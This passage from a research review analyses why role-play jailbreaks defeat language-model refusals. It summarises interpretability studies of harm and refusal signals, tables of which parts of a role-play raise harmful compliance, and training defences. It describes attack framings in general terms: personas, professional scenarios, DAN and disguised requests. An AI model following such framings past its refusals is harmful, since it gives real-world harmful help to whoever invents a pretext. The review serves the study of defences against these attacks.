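A separate privacy test does have a baseline. Markovic (2026) reports in *"Drunk" AI is terrible at keeping secrets* that the original GPT-4 judged it acceptable to reveal a secret in 6 per cent of scenarios, against 54 per cent when asked to act drunk and 75 per cent after fine-tuning on drunk text. For that model, the request alone accounted for most of the increase. The two Llama models approved of revealing the secret every time at baseline, so their scores could not get worse. The study gives some support to the idea that a persona can weaken a model's restraint, but its fine-tuning results, which the announcement emphasised,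 are poor evidence for it.

### Framings that leave the assistant in place

Many framings succeed without the model taking on another character. Franco linked Fable 5.1's worst results to professional framings, such as the compliance team's, in which the user claims a job and the assistant still speaks as itself. Past-tense questions also keep the assistant as the speaker.

Findings about what moves a model along the assistant axis strengthen this objection. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues found that technical questions, practical how-to requests and well-defined tasks kept models near the assistant end, where harmful answers were very rare. A compliance team's request looks like such a task, yet white-collar crime was among Fable 5.1's weakest subjects. Nobody has published the positions of Fable 5.1's activations on such an axis, so the professional framings may have shifted them. If they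 didn't, the assistant character can itself give harmful help, and this view explains only some of the framings that work.

Supporters could say that a professional setting changes which assistant the model presents, for example from a general helper to a specialist's colleague. Marks and colleagues allow for this kind of change. In their account, jailbreaks that contain many examples of the assistant complying work because the examples give the model strong evidence that this assistant complies with everything. But if any change of context counts as a change of character, the view can explain every successful jailbreak after the fact. For the view to add anything distinctive, supporters have to predict which contexts change the character, and by how much.

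### Villains who don't help

A well-trained assistant can also play a villain without giving usable help. In one of Lu and Gallagher's case studies, Qwen played a broker of inside information and gave unethical advice. With the cap in place, it still accepted the part but refused the harmful questions or suggested legal alternatives. At least in that conversation, then, the model could play a character without adopting the character's willingness to do harm.

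Models may even keep too much of the assistant's character when they play villains. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) tested how convincingly leading models play characters of differing morality and found that they performed worse as the characters became less moral. Models had particular trouble with deceitful and manipulative characters, often making them crudely aggressive instead. The test measured acting, not harmful help, but it suggests that training the assistant character also affects the other characters a model plays.

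Refusals can also occur where nobody is speaking as the assistant, at least for extreme harms. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the opening of a document on making a biological weapon, not formatted as a conversation, and it always changed the subject. They suggest that some of the assistant's traits may carry over into everything the model writes. They also cite evidence that a small share of the features in trained chat models, including some related to refusal, don't exist in the base models. A more defensible version of the view is that refusals are strongest in the assistant's voice and carry over to other characters to varying degrees, depending on the model and the harm. Training could increase that carry-over, and OpenAI's rule that a persona doesn't remove its firm boundaries requires it.

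### What the persona should do

Even this weaker version is testable. It predicts that the persona is the most influential part of a role-play. For the same request, replacing the assistant with another speaker should reduce refusals more than adding a fictional or professional scenario or giving instructions about format. An unscrupulous character should also give more harmful answers than a kind one, even if both are equally unfamiliar. A novelist should get fewer harmful answers by asking the assistant to narrate a scene than by asking it to speak as the murderer.

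Overall success rates can't test this because they don't separate the effect of the persona from that of the scenario, which the next section takes up. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026), for example, reports that role-play cut refusal rates from 41.0–99.4 per cent to 0–10.4 per cent, but these figures are averaged over four framings. Steering offers a further check. If this view is right, moving a model towards the assistant end should remove most of the advantage of a villainous persona but do much less against a professional scenario in which the model was already speaking as the assistant.

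## Whether the model still recognises harm inside a role-play

A model that answers a harmful request inside a role-play may have failed in different ways. The framing may have kept it from recognising the harm, it may have recognised the harm and still not refused, or it may have been writing as a character who wouldn't refuse. We can't tell which happened from the answer alone, because all three produce the same harmful answer.

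Under the strict form of the coverage view, the model misses the harm because the story is unfamiliar. Under the ordinary-work view, it recognises what the user is asking for but treats the context as a reason to help. Under the character view, it may also recognise the harm, but the persona keeps it from refusing. Measuring internal signs that the model recognises harm can therefore test the coverage view, and comparing the parts of a role-play can help to separate the other two.

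### Separate signals for harm and refusal

Researchers first found a clear internal signal for refusal. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Using the subtraction of averages described earlier, they compared activations for 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions at the template tokens between the user's message and the model's reply. This gave a candidate direction for each layer and token position, and they kept the one that best controlled refusals on a separate set of instructions.

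Adding this direction to the activations made the models refuse harmless requests too. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list three benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. The direction therefore helps cause refusals.

The refusal direction is found by contrasting harmful instructions with harmless ones, but models also decline questions they can't answer. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of refusal using 213 sets of matched questions. For example, a model might have to decline one question because it concerns a fictional person, and a similar one because it asks for a real person's private details. At the layer where they agreed most, the directions for the two kinds of refusal had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79, so much of the refusal direction must represent declining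 for any reason, rather than harm itself.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a distinct direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal. However, steering a model along any of them had much the same effect, making it refuse more harmful requests but also more harmless ones.

*LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looks for a harm signal separate from refusal. It examines activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the template's closing markers. Prompts grouped by whether the request was harmful at the first position, but by whether the model was about to refuse at the second. A harmful request that the model would answer therefore fell among the harmless ones at the second position.

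Moving the activations along either direction can make a model refuse, so refusals alone can't show that the two directions differ. The researchers therefore added a question to each instruction, asking whether it could cause harm, and told the model to reply "No" or "Certainly". When they moved a harmless instruction's activations along the harm direction, the reply changed from "No" to "Certainly". When they moved them along the refusal direction instead, the reply generally stayed "No".

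The result for the harm direction is the more convincing of the two. "No" is the correct reply for a harmless instruction, but it also often begins a refusal, and Zhao and colleagues accept that the refusal direction may mainly prompt such words. A reply that stays at "No" is therefore weak evidence that the model's judgement stayed the same. The harm direction produces "Certainly", which is nearly the opposite of a refusal, so it must carry something besides a tendency to refuse.

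On jailbreak prompts, the refusal signal was generally low, while the harm signal stayed high for some methods. A detector based on the harm signal in Alibaba's Qwen2 correctly classified 75 per cent of prompts that used persuasion, compared with 17.8 per cent for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier. At least for those prompts, Qwen2 held information about the harm that its replies didn't reflect.

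Signals read at the end of an instruction call for caution because a high harm value may partly reflect the final word or punctuation mark. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that the token that ended the instruction explained the harm direction's values in 71 of 75 training runs. After correction for this token, models trained in the same way agreed about as closely on the harm values as on the refusal values, so some common signal seems to remain.

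### The same request with and without a role-play

In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li tracked both signals through role-play. They used four open-weight models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 14B) and 920 harmful requests from two public collections, AdvBench and HarmBench. For each request, they wrote a harmless counterpart with the same topic, grammatical form and output format. They placed both versions in four professional role-plays: academic analysis, military intelligence, a security exercise and historical research.

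The role-plays removed most refusals of the harmful requests, leaving at most 10.4 per cent on average. Qwen3 changed the most, refusing 99.4 per cent of the plain AdvBench requests but none inside any role-play. The historical setting was the least effective on the other three models, which still refused between 12.7 and 21.0 per cent of requests.

To look inside the models, the researchers subtracted the average activations on the harmless requests from the average on the harmful ones. They did this once for the plain requests, which gives a contrast **r**, and once for the same requests inside a role-play, which gives a contrast **δ**. Their score is the projection of **δ** on **r**, relative to the length of **r**:

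score = (**δ** · **r**) / |**r**|²

A score of 1 means the contrast is as strong along the original line as it was without the role-play, and 0 means none of it remains along that line. Real activations have thousands of dimensions, but this example uses two. If **r** = (4, 0), its squared length is 16. A contrast of (3.1, 1) scores (3.1 × 4 + 1 × 0) / 16, or about 0.78. A contrast of (0.4, 0.3) scores 1.6 / 16 = 0.10. The second number in each contrast doesn't affect the score, because it measures change at right angles to **r**.

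Chowdhury and colleagues calculated the score separately for the request itself and for the template tokens that open the reply, which are the last tokens the model processes before it starts writing. They also distinguished requests that the model stopped refusing inside the role-play from those it still refused. The scores below are for AdvBench, averaged over the last quarter of each model's layers.

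| Model | At the request, refusal lost | At the request, refusal kept | Where the answer begins, refusal lost | Where the answer begins, refusal kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.30 |

When the role-play removed the refusal, the score was between 0.75 and 0.80 at the request but between 0.09 and 0.14 where the answer begins. When the model still refused, the score where the answer begins was between 0.26 and 0.30. The score at the request was about the same in both groups, so it is a poor predictor of whether the model will refuse. This fits a model that detects the harm but does not refuse because of it, and it counts against the strict version of the coverage view.

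Qwen3 showed the same drop, from 0.76 to 0.07, but had no surviving refusals to compare. HarmBench gave similar results. The researchers also tried role-plays that other models had written, with 50 requests for each of three target models. Between 46 and 62 per cent of the requests succeeded, and their scores were again high at the request (0.88 to 0.94) and low where the answer begins (0.05 to 0.09).

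A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, resisted better, still refusing 64.8 per cent of the AdvBench requests inside the security exercise. The 8B version refused 8.5 per cent, although refusals were identified differently for the two models. When the larger model did give harmful help, its scores fell in the same way, from 0.74 to 0.07.

### How far the scores show recognition

Part of this result follows from how the models are built. They process text from left to right, so words after a request can't change the activations on the request itself. In these role-plays, the instructions on how to answer came after the request, so they couldn't have changed the first score, however strongly they influenced the reply. Only text before the request, such as the persona and the opening of the scenario, could have lowered that score.

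The harmful and harmless versions of a request also contain different words, so the contrast between them must partly reflect wording. A score of 0.80 shows that the model still represents the two versions differently in roughly the usual way, but not that it represents one of them as dangerous.

The low score where the answer begins is also ambiguous, because a change in either average could have closed the gap between them. The role-play may have made the harmful requests look acceptable or the harmless ones look worse. Some evidence supports the second possibility. With the scenario and answer instructions of the military and security settings, but no persona, the judge found harmful content in 32 to 43 per cent of the replies to *harmless* requests, so the framing apparently elicited harmful material that nobody had asked for. Still, the models almost never refused these harmless requests,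 so they weren't treating them like plain harmful ones.

For the Llama and Qwen models, the plain requests also had a one-line system message calling the model a helpful assistant, which the role-plays lacked. Removing that message could explain some of the fall in refusals. Gemma had no system message in either condition, and its scores fell in the same way, so the missing message is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

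### Which part of the role-play matters

Chowdhury and colleagues also tested all eight combinations of persona, scenario and answer instructions, keeping the system prompt policy the same. The table gives averages for three of the models, excluding Qwen3. The remaining replies were neither refusals nor harmful help.

| Added to the request | Harmful help | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.9% | 78.0% |
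| Persona | 17.7% | 73.3% |
| Scenario | 19.3% | 64.0% |
| Answer instructions | 26.4% | 64.6% |
| Persona and scenario | 50.5% | 23.6% |
| Persona and answer instructions | 50.9% | 40.3% |
| Scenario and answer instructions | 65.8% | 23.7% |
| All three | 80.2% | 4.4% |

Individually, the three parts raised harmful help by 3.7, 5.4 and 12.5 points, or about 22 in total, but together they raised it by 66. A test of the persona alone would therefore have suggested that personas hardly matter, and the result for the full role-play would not by itself show which part was responsible.

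Averaged over all four models, adding the scenario to the answer instructions raised harmful help by 38.4 points, and adding the answer instructions to the scenario raised it by 53.7. Adding the persona to both raised it by 12.4.

The last figure understates the persona's effect, because most requests already drew harmful help without the persona. In the three-model results, adding a persona to a prompt that had only the scenario raised harmful help by 31.2 points. A fairer comparison averages each part's effect over the six possible orders of adding the three parts. Using the figures in the table, this gives about 15 points for the persona, 24 for the scenario and 27 for the answer instructions.

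The persona's effect is also the least certain. The judge marked 9,302 of the 58,496 replies in this experiment as uncertain, about one in six. If all the uncertain and unclassified replies were mislabelled in the least favourable way, adding the persona to the other two parts could have changed harmful help by anywhere from −26.5 to +46.3 points. The effects of the scenario and the answer instructions stay positive even then. Errors that extreme are unlikely, but the estimate of the persona's effect depends more on the judge's labels than the other two estimates do.

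### What this does to the character view

On the character view, the persona should be the most influential part of a role-play, but in this study it was the least influential. The scenario and answer instructions together raised harmful help from 13.9 to 65.8 per cent without a persona, so a change of speaker can't be the main reason that refusals disappear in professional framings like these.

The study was not a very demanding test of that view, though, because its personas were analysts, officers and other professionals. On the assistant axis that Lu, Gallagher and colleagues measured, evaluators and consultants were close to the default assistant, so professional personas may barely shift the model away from that default. The study did not test personas such as a criminal or a demon, which might have had a much larger effect.

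The ordinary-work view explains the interaction between the parts fairly well. A demand for a detailed operational report seems odd when attached to a bare request for something harmful, but a military briefing gives it an apparent purpose. The instructions, in turn, specify how much detail the scenario requires. However, the coverage view can explain the interaction too, since a prompt with three unusual parts probably resembles the refusal examples less than a prompt with one.

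The answer instructions set out the task and the format, and in at least one of the role-plays they also put real-world rules aside for the exercise, which comes close to an override command. The MLCommons results suggest that override commands do little by themselves, but one may do more when a scenario supplies a reason for it. The researchers kept the answer instructions together, so we can't tell from their results how much the wording about real-world rules contributed.

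### Restoring the refusal signal

If a role-play works by weakening the signal where the answer begins, restoring that signal should restore refusals. The researchers calculated the difference between the plain contrast and the role-play contrast at that position, then added it to the model's activations without changing the prompt. In Llama, with the best settings, this restored refusal for every request that had succeeded under role-play. In Qwen3, it raised refusals by 99.2 points in the security exercise but by only 0.2 in the military setting.

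The edit shows that activations at this position can control refusal. It is weaker evidence that the role-plays worked because these activations were lost. Arditi and colleagues had already made models refuse a question about yoga by adding a similar direction, so the edit might force refusals no matter why the model had stopped refusing. The researchers also built and tested the edit on the same requests, and reported the best results from the many layers and strengths they tried.

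The researchers used a second set of edits to test the separate parts on requests they had not used in the construction. They moved the activations from their average with the scenario towards their average without it. In role-plays without a persona, this cut harmful help by 13.2 to 71.7 points, depending on the model. But it also raised refusals of harmless requests by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma. Much of the apparent safety gain in those two models was therefore a general increase in refusals.

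A narrower edit to Llama worked better. The researchers edited three attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another, in a single layer. They replaced each head's output with the output it gave for the same request without the scenario. Harmful help fell by 56.2 points (95 per cent interval 49.6 to 62.6), while refusals of harmless requests rose by only 0.4 points.

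This suggests that the scenario affects Llama's answers partly through a small number of components, and that refusals can be restored without spreading to harmless requests. The edit isn't a practical defence, because it requires a second run of the model with the scenario already identified and removed. Only 14.3 per cent of the replies to harmless requests were useful before the edit, so the test could hardly have shown a large drop in usefulness.

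### Whether other jailbreaks fail in the same way

Role-play may affect the model's internal signals differently from other jailbreaks. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, measured the harm and refusal signals during three kinds of successful attack on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Like Zhao and colleagues, they measured the harm signal at the end of the instruction and the refusal signal just before the reply.

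| Attack | Harm signal before the answer | Refusal signal before the answer |
|---|---|---|
| DAN persona | present | suppressed |
| Repeated rewording of the request | suppressed | present |
| Request disguised as computer code | suppressed | suppressed |

The DAN result agrees with the role-play scores, even though the DAN persona has little in common with a military analyst. The other two rows show that a jailbreak can also hide the harm from the model. Mismatched generalisation is therefore a better explanation for the jailbreak that disguises the request as code than for DAN.

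Oddly, the reworded prompts succeeded even though the refusal signal was present. Measuring activity along the refusal direction before the answer is therefore not enough to predict what the model will do, at least at the late layer that Chua and colleagues highlight. The rewording may also have changed the request enough for the model to treat it as a different, milder question.

Chua and colleagues then averaged the activations over the first 32 tokens of each answer. With DAN and with rewording, both signals were now strong, and the answers grouped with ordinary harmful text. They conclude that the model recognises what it is writing, but too late to change course. This is less surprising than recognition beforehand would be, because the activations must reflect the harmful text the model has just produced. Still, it suggests that a model could notice the problem partway through an answer,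 even if the prompt had disguised it.

An older study, *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2024), reached a different conclusion. It tested 25 kinds of jailbreak on four models from 2023 and early 2024, using 352 harmful requests. Effective jailbreaks, including persona prompts, lowered the harm signal in most of the models, which would support the idea that the model fails to notice the harm. But the size of the reduction had no clear relationship to how often a jailbreak succeeded.

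The disagreement may come from where each study measured. Ball and colleagues took their harm signal at the tag that closes the user's instruction, where Arditi and colleagues had found that activations reflect the decision to refuse. The drop in the signal may therefore show that the model was less inclined to refuse, rather than that it no longer recognised the harm. Ball and colleagues knew of this problem and repeated the analysis with activations averaged over all the tokens, which reduces the influence of that position without removing it.

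In their other main experiment, they tested whether different jailbreaks share a mechanism. For each kind of jailbreak, they calculated the average change it caused in the model's activations, then subtracted that change while the model processed jailbreaks of every kind. Attacks that had always succeeded now succeeded between 0 and 14 per cent of the time on average, depending on the model and which change they subtracted. Subtracting a random vector of the same length left the rate between 57 and 71 per cent.

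*What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (Kirch, Weisser and colleagues, 2025) reports results that count against the single shared mechanism suggested by the preceding evidence. The researchers collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts using 35 methods and trained probes, which are small classifiers, to predict from a model's activations whether an attempt would succeed. On methods the probes had seen, accuracy was above 80 per cent for three of the five open-weight models and at least 70 per cent for the other two. On methods left out of training, mean accuracy was typically below 70 per cent, and many probes did worse than random guessing.

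Both results can be true, because jailbreaks might prevent refusals in different ways and still respond to the same push towards refusing, as the yoga question did. Predicting whether a jailbreak will succeed is harder, because the probe has to detect whatever made that particular attack work. Kirch and colleagues' results are therefore the better reason to doubt that a finding about one family of jailbreaks applies to the rest. The Safety Relay results are good evidence about professional role-plays on small models, but much weaker evidence about encodings, verse or changes of tense.

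### Models that write down the risk and comply

Activations are indirect evidence, but some models also write out their reasoning before they answer. *Knowing-but-Doing* (Qin, Lian and colleagues, 2026) studied role-play jailbreaks in which models evidently recognised the safety risk, since their reasoning acknowledged it, but still gave harmful help. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had earlier seen the same thing in OpenAI's o1 models when they phrased harmful requests as questions about the past.

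Qin and colleagues describe the problem as moral disengagement, a term from psychology for the ways people excuse conduct they would normally condemn. The comparison fits the ordinary-work view, in which the excuse comes from the context. It also fits the character view if the excuse belongs to the character. However, a model's written reasoning does not always show why it acts, and a sentence about risk may be a habit of style with little influence on the answer.

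More reasoning doesn't necessarily help either. Chowdhury and colleagues tested Qwen3 14B, a small model from 2025, with its reasoning mode on and off. Inside the role-plays, its rate of harmful help on AdvBench was 91.1 per cent with reasoning and 97.4 per cent without. On HarmBench, the rates were 87.9 and 87.5 per cent. The comparison isn't exact because the model had more room to write in reasoning mode, but a large protective effect would have been visible. Developers of the leading models may have trained theirs to use such reasoning better.

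The Safety Relay study tested no override commands, but the same two scores could be used to compare them with role-plays. If an override command left the signal strong where the answer begins, while a role-play of the same length weakened it, that would trace the model's different responses to a difference in this internal signal. If both weakened it equally and the model still refused after the override command, the refusal would have to come from something else, such as a learned reaction to the command itself.

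## Whether training on more framings closes the gap

A developer who finds that role-play gets past a model's refusals can add role-plays to the refusal training. How much this helps depends on what the model learns from them. It may learn to refuse only stories like the ones it saw, and then each new kind of framing will need its own examples. Or it may learn a rule, such as never to write working malware whatever character it is playing, which would also apply to stories missing from the training.

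Fine-tuning on past-tense questions stopped the past-tense attack even on new requests. But that result fits both possibilities, because training and testing used the same framing. A better experiment would train a model on some framings and test it on others.

### Plain requests, disguised requests and harmless lookalikes

An early project came fairly close to this. In *WildTeaming at Scale*, Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024) built WildJailbreak, a public set of 262,000 prompts with suitable answers. They started with about 17,000 prompts from real conversation logs, all of which could draw harmful answers from a lightly trained model. GPT-4 identified about 5,700 distinct tactics in these prompts. Models then disguised plain harmful requests by rewriting each with two to seven randomly chosen tactics.

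WildJailbreak also contains two kinds of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Some are plain questions that sound alarming, and others are written like jailbreaks but ask for nothing harmful. The dataset pairs harmful prompts with refusals and harmless ones with helpful answers.

The researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model on ordinary instruction data, with refusals removed, plus different parts of WildJailbreak. They tested each version on plain harmful requests, new disguised requests from the same generator, and human-written jailbreak templates collected by Shen and colleagues. They also counted how often each version refused harmless prompts in disguise.

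| Safety examples in training | Plain harmful requests: attack success | Disguised requests: attack success | Human-written templates: attack success | Harmless disguised prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 66.0% | 0.8% |
| Plain harmful | 5.0% | 58.2% | 49.3% | 2.0% |
| Plain harmful and lookalikes | 1.9% | 57.5% | 43.7% | 1.2% |
| Disguised harmful | 32.1% | 1.0% | 44.3% | 54.8% |
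| Disguised harmful and lookalikes | 20.8% | 2.5% | 16.0% | 2.8% |
| Both kinds of harmful | 5.7% | 0.2% | 36.7% | 54.4% |
| All four | 3.1% | 1.7% | 14.0% | 1.6% |

Training on plain requests almost eliminated harmful answers to plain requests, but the model still gave harmful answers to more than half of the disguised ones. This supports the coverage view. Training on disguised requests didn't fully carry over to plain ones either, although plain requests seem easier to refuse.

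A model trained only on disguised harmful requests refused 54.8 per cent of harmless prompts in disguise, and the human-written templates, which came from another source, still succeeded against it 44.3 per cent of the time. Adding harmless lookalikes, which the model was trained to answer, nearly eliminated the unnecessary refusals, as one would expect. More surprisingly, adding them also cut the templates' success rate to 16.0 per cent.

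When every disguised prompt in its training was harmful, the model probably learned to refuse anything written in the generator's style. This was enough to get every training answer right, but it would help little against prompts that people wrote in other styles. Once half the disguised prompts were harmless, the style no longer predicted the right answer, and the model had to respond to the request underneath. The versions with lookalikes may also have had more training examples, but that probably isn't the main reason they did better. Adding plain lookalikes to plain harmful requests lowered the templates' success rate by only 5.6 points, compared with 28.3 points when both were disguised.

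If this explanation is right, developers who want a rule that holds across framings should train on harmless stories as well as harmful ones. The same advice follows from the ordinary-work view, on which a fictional frame is weak evidence of whether a request is harmful. Over-refusal may then be a safety problem as well as a nuisance. A model that refuses many harmless role-plays may be relying on their style, and a harmful request in a new style could get past it.

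The experiment is a limited test of role-play. The 1.7 per cent success rate for disguised requests comes from prompts generated by the same process as the training data, so the 14.0 per cent for human-written templates is a better guide to new attacks. Even those templates weren't wholly new to the model, because the tactics in the training data came from real users, some of whom had probably tried DAN or something like it. Jiang and colleagues also didn't hold back a whole family of tactics from training, though with 5,700 tactics, someone could remove every persona and story and then test the model on role-plays alone.

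Training on 2,000 examples from WildJailbreak improved the model a lot, but it needed up to 60,000, mixed with 150,000 ordinary examples, to handle more than 95 per cent of harmful and harmless prompts well. If the model had learned a simple rule from the first few thousand examples, it shouldn't have needed so many more. But it was small even for 2024, and a stronger model might learn such a rule sooner.

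### Rewarding a safe answer

All of this training still teaches a model to decide whether to refuse a request. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a different method, which OpenAI used for GPT-5. It rewards the model for answers that are both safe and useful, whatever the user seems to intend.

Two questions that ask for the same technical details about pyrotechnics illustrate the weakness of conventional refusal training. OpenAI's o3, an earlier reasoning model trained this way, refused the question that sounded malicious but fully answered the one that sounded legitimate. GPT-5 declined to give the details even when the question sounded legitimate, and offered safer help instead.

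The training starts with examples of three kinds of reply: a full answer, a partial answer that stays general, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. In the reinforcement learning that follows, one reward model scores how well a reply obeys the safety policy (*s*) and another scores how helpful it is (*h*), both from 0 to 1. The reward is

*r* = *h* × *s*

A seriously unsafe reply gets an *s* of 0 and so no reward, however useful it is. A blunt refusal is safe but unhelpful, so it gets little reward. When a full answer would be unsafe, the model gets the most reward by helping in some other way.

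Suppose a novelist asks for a scene in which a burglar defeats an alarm. These scores are invented:

| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene with instructions that would work | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Refusal with no explanation | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.20 |
| Scene without the working details | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.80 |

Conventional refusal training would first require the grader to decide whether the request was acceptable. If the grader accepted the novel as a good reason, the scene with working instructions could get the highest score. That decision relies on the stated purpose, the part of a role-play that is easiest for a dishonest user to invent. Working instructions are equally usable whether they come from the assistant, a burglar in a novel or a security consultant.

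### How well it worked

To isolate the effect of the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini. Both had the same architecture and amount of safety training, but one learned when to refuse and the other learned safe completions. The team also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5. Those two models differ in many other ways, so comparing them reveals less about the method.

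In one test, three to five people judged each pair of replies to 2,000 real ChatGPT prompts related to illegal activity. The reviewers didn't see OpenAI's policy. They could rate both replies equally helpful, so the last column doesn't add up to 100 per cent for either pair.

| Model | Replies rated safe | Judged more helpful than its rival |
|---|---|---|
| Matched model, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
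| Matched model, safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

In the matched comparison, helpfulness improved much more than safety. The method also made the remaining mistakes less serious. Replies that reviewers rated clearly unsafe, the lowest of four ratings, fell by a third in the matched comparison and by half between o3 and GPT-5 Thinking.

An automated grader scored four replies to each prompt in a larger set of about 9,000. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on prompts with unclear intent and by 10 on malicious ones. In the matched comparison, safe completions improved safety on the unclear prompts and left it about the same overall on the others, though it fell slightly on malicious requests about illegal activity. Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures there were probably minor.

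Many role-play jailbreaks would presumably count as prompts with unclear intent, so the improvement on such prompts is encouraging. But Yuan and colleagues took their prompts from ordinary ChatGPT use and give no separate results for role-play. An improvement on ambiguous chemistry questions may not carry over to someone who keeps rewriting a story until the model complies.

The framing could still influence the reward. Both reward models read the user's prompt along with the reply, so a persuasive story might make a harmful passage look harmless. OpenAI's policy also considers intent, since the model should refuse even general information when a user says they want to hurt someone. Judging the output works best when a writer can leave out the dangerous details. A burglary scene doesn't need a working method, but a scene of psychological manipulation may need the manipulative words themselves.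 Psychological manipulation was one of the subjects on which Franco found Fable 5.1 weakest.

### Training models to think about a request first

Safety-completion training builds on deliberative alignment, a method OpenAI introduced in 2024 and used for o1 and o3. As Yuan and colleagues describe it, the developers first give a reasoning model a prompt and the relevant safety policy, and tell it to consult the policy before answering. They save the reasoning and the answer, discard examples where the answer is unsafe, and train the model on the rest with the policy removed from the prompt. The model learns to recall the policy and apply it without seeing it. Reinforcement learning then rewards correct decisions.

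Training on a written policy should in principle carry over to new framings better than training on examples of refusals, because a model can apply the same policy to a story it has not seen before. But a model can recall the policy and still misapply it. In the pyrotechnics example, o3 treated the legitimate-sounding question as an ordinary technical task, and its reasoning contained no safety concern.

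*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (Kim and Kumar, 2026) found signs that reasoning often has little effect on the decision. Kim and Kumar gave 1,000 harmful WildJailbreak prompts to four open-weight reasoning models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. For most prompts, the reasoning stayed safe and never explored a harmful reading. When it became harmful, the answer tended to become harmful too. They compare such reasoning to a rubber stamp on a decision the model has already made. That would help explain why Chowdhury and colleagues found Qwen3 14B almost as likely to give harmful help inside a role-play with its reasoning on as with it off.

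Kim and Kumar's remedy is to reward a small model for exploring harmful ideas in its reasoning and then giving a safe answer. An automated moderation tool rates how harmful each part is from 0 to 1, and on harmful prompts the rewards are

reasoning reward = the smaller of 0.3 and the harmfulness of the reasoning

answer reward = 1 − the harmfulness of the answer

The cap of 0.3 removes any incentive for extreme reasoning. On harmless prompts, the model simply earns a reward for being helpful.

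The researchers needed several attempts to get the two rewards to work together. When they applied the sum of the rewards to the whole output, the reasoning grew steadily more harmful, even on harmless prompts, and answers to those prompts got worse. When they stopped training on outputs whose answers were already safe, the reasoning became less harmful. The method worked once they applied the reasoning reward only to the reasoning tokens and the answer reward only to the answer tokens.

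SEAR-1.5B scored 0.930 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines how well a model resists two automated attacks with how readily it answers harmless questions that sound alarming. A version rewarded only for safe answers scored 0.892, and a rival safety-trained model with over four times as many parameters scored 0.909.

The researchers also replaced the start of the model's reasoning with harmful text that another model had written. This resembles a role-play in that the model has to turn back partway through. On one set of harmful requests, SEAR-1.5B's answers averaged a safety score of 0.901, compared with 0.869 for the version with only the answer reward. On another set, the scores were 0.815 and 0.769. The gains are modest, and another judge might find smaller ones, because the moderation tool that produced these scores also supplied the rewards.

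Kim and Kumar's approach, which rewards a model for getting from harmful thoughts to a safe answer, is relevant to role-play because it trains the step that seems to fail there. In the small models that Chowdhury and colleagues studied, information about the harm was present at the request but had little influence where the answer began. But neither of Kim and Kumar's automated attacks was specifically a role-play, and their main aim was to reduce over-refusal, so it is unclear whether the skill carries over to a convincing story.

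Written reasoning may also become a less complete record of how models decide. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If a model can decide how to answer a role-play prompt without writing out why, training that targets the written reasoning may have less effect on the decision.

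### Explaining refusals

Training examples can also teach a reason for each refusal. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, separated a typical refusal into a stock apology, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that", and an explanation of what is wrong with the request. They fine-tuned four base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples in which the response gave the apology alone, the explanation alone or both.

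The table shows results for two of the models. The first figure in each row is the share of harmless but alarming-sounding questions that the model answered, averaged over two test sets. The second is the average success rate of attacks on the model across four jailbreak benchmarks.

| Model and training answers | Harmless questions answered | Jailbreak success |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, apology only | 46% | 25% |
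| Llama 3.1 8B, apology and explanation | 40% | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, explanation only | 65% | 20% |
| Mistral 7B, apology only | 55% | 27% |
| Mistral 7B, apology and explanation | 52% | 16% |
| Mistral 7B, explanation only | 76% | 15% |

Adding an explanation made both models more resistant to jailbreaks. Removing the apology as well made little difference to resistance but greatly reduced over-refusal. Kim and Kim argue that the stock apology teaches a model to react to superficial cues such as alarming words. When they moved the apology from the start of the answer to the end, over-refusal fell even though the content was nearly the same. This fits the idea that the opening words of a reply largely determine whether a model refuses.

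Llama answered 75 per cent of the harmless questions when it was trained on explanations that named the particular problem, compared with 63 per cent when the training answers referred only to "this type of query" or something similar. Training on explanations without the apology made Llama slightly less safe, raising its compliance with one set of plain harmful requests from 2 to 6 per cent.

These results suggest that a refusal with a reason teaches a model more about the request than a refusal alone does. The jailbreak benchmarks mix many kinds of attack, so the results don't show that the model learned a rule for role-play. An explanation also adds a lot of text to each example, so some of the benefit may come from the extra training rather than the reasons.

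### Lessons that carry over, and lessons that don't

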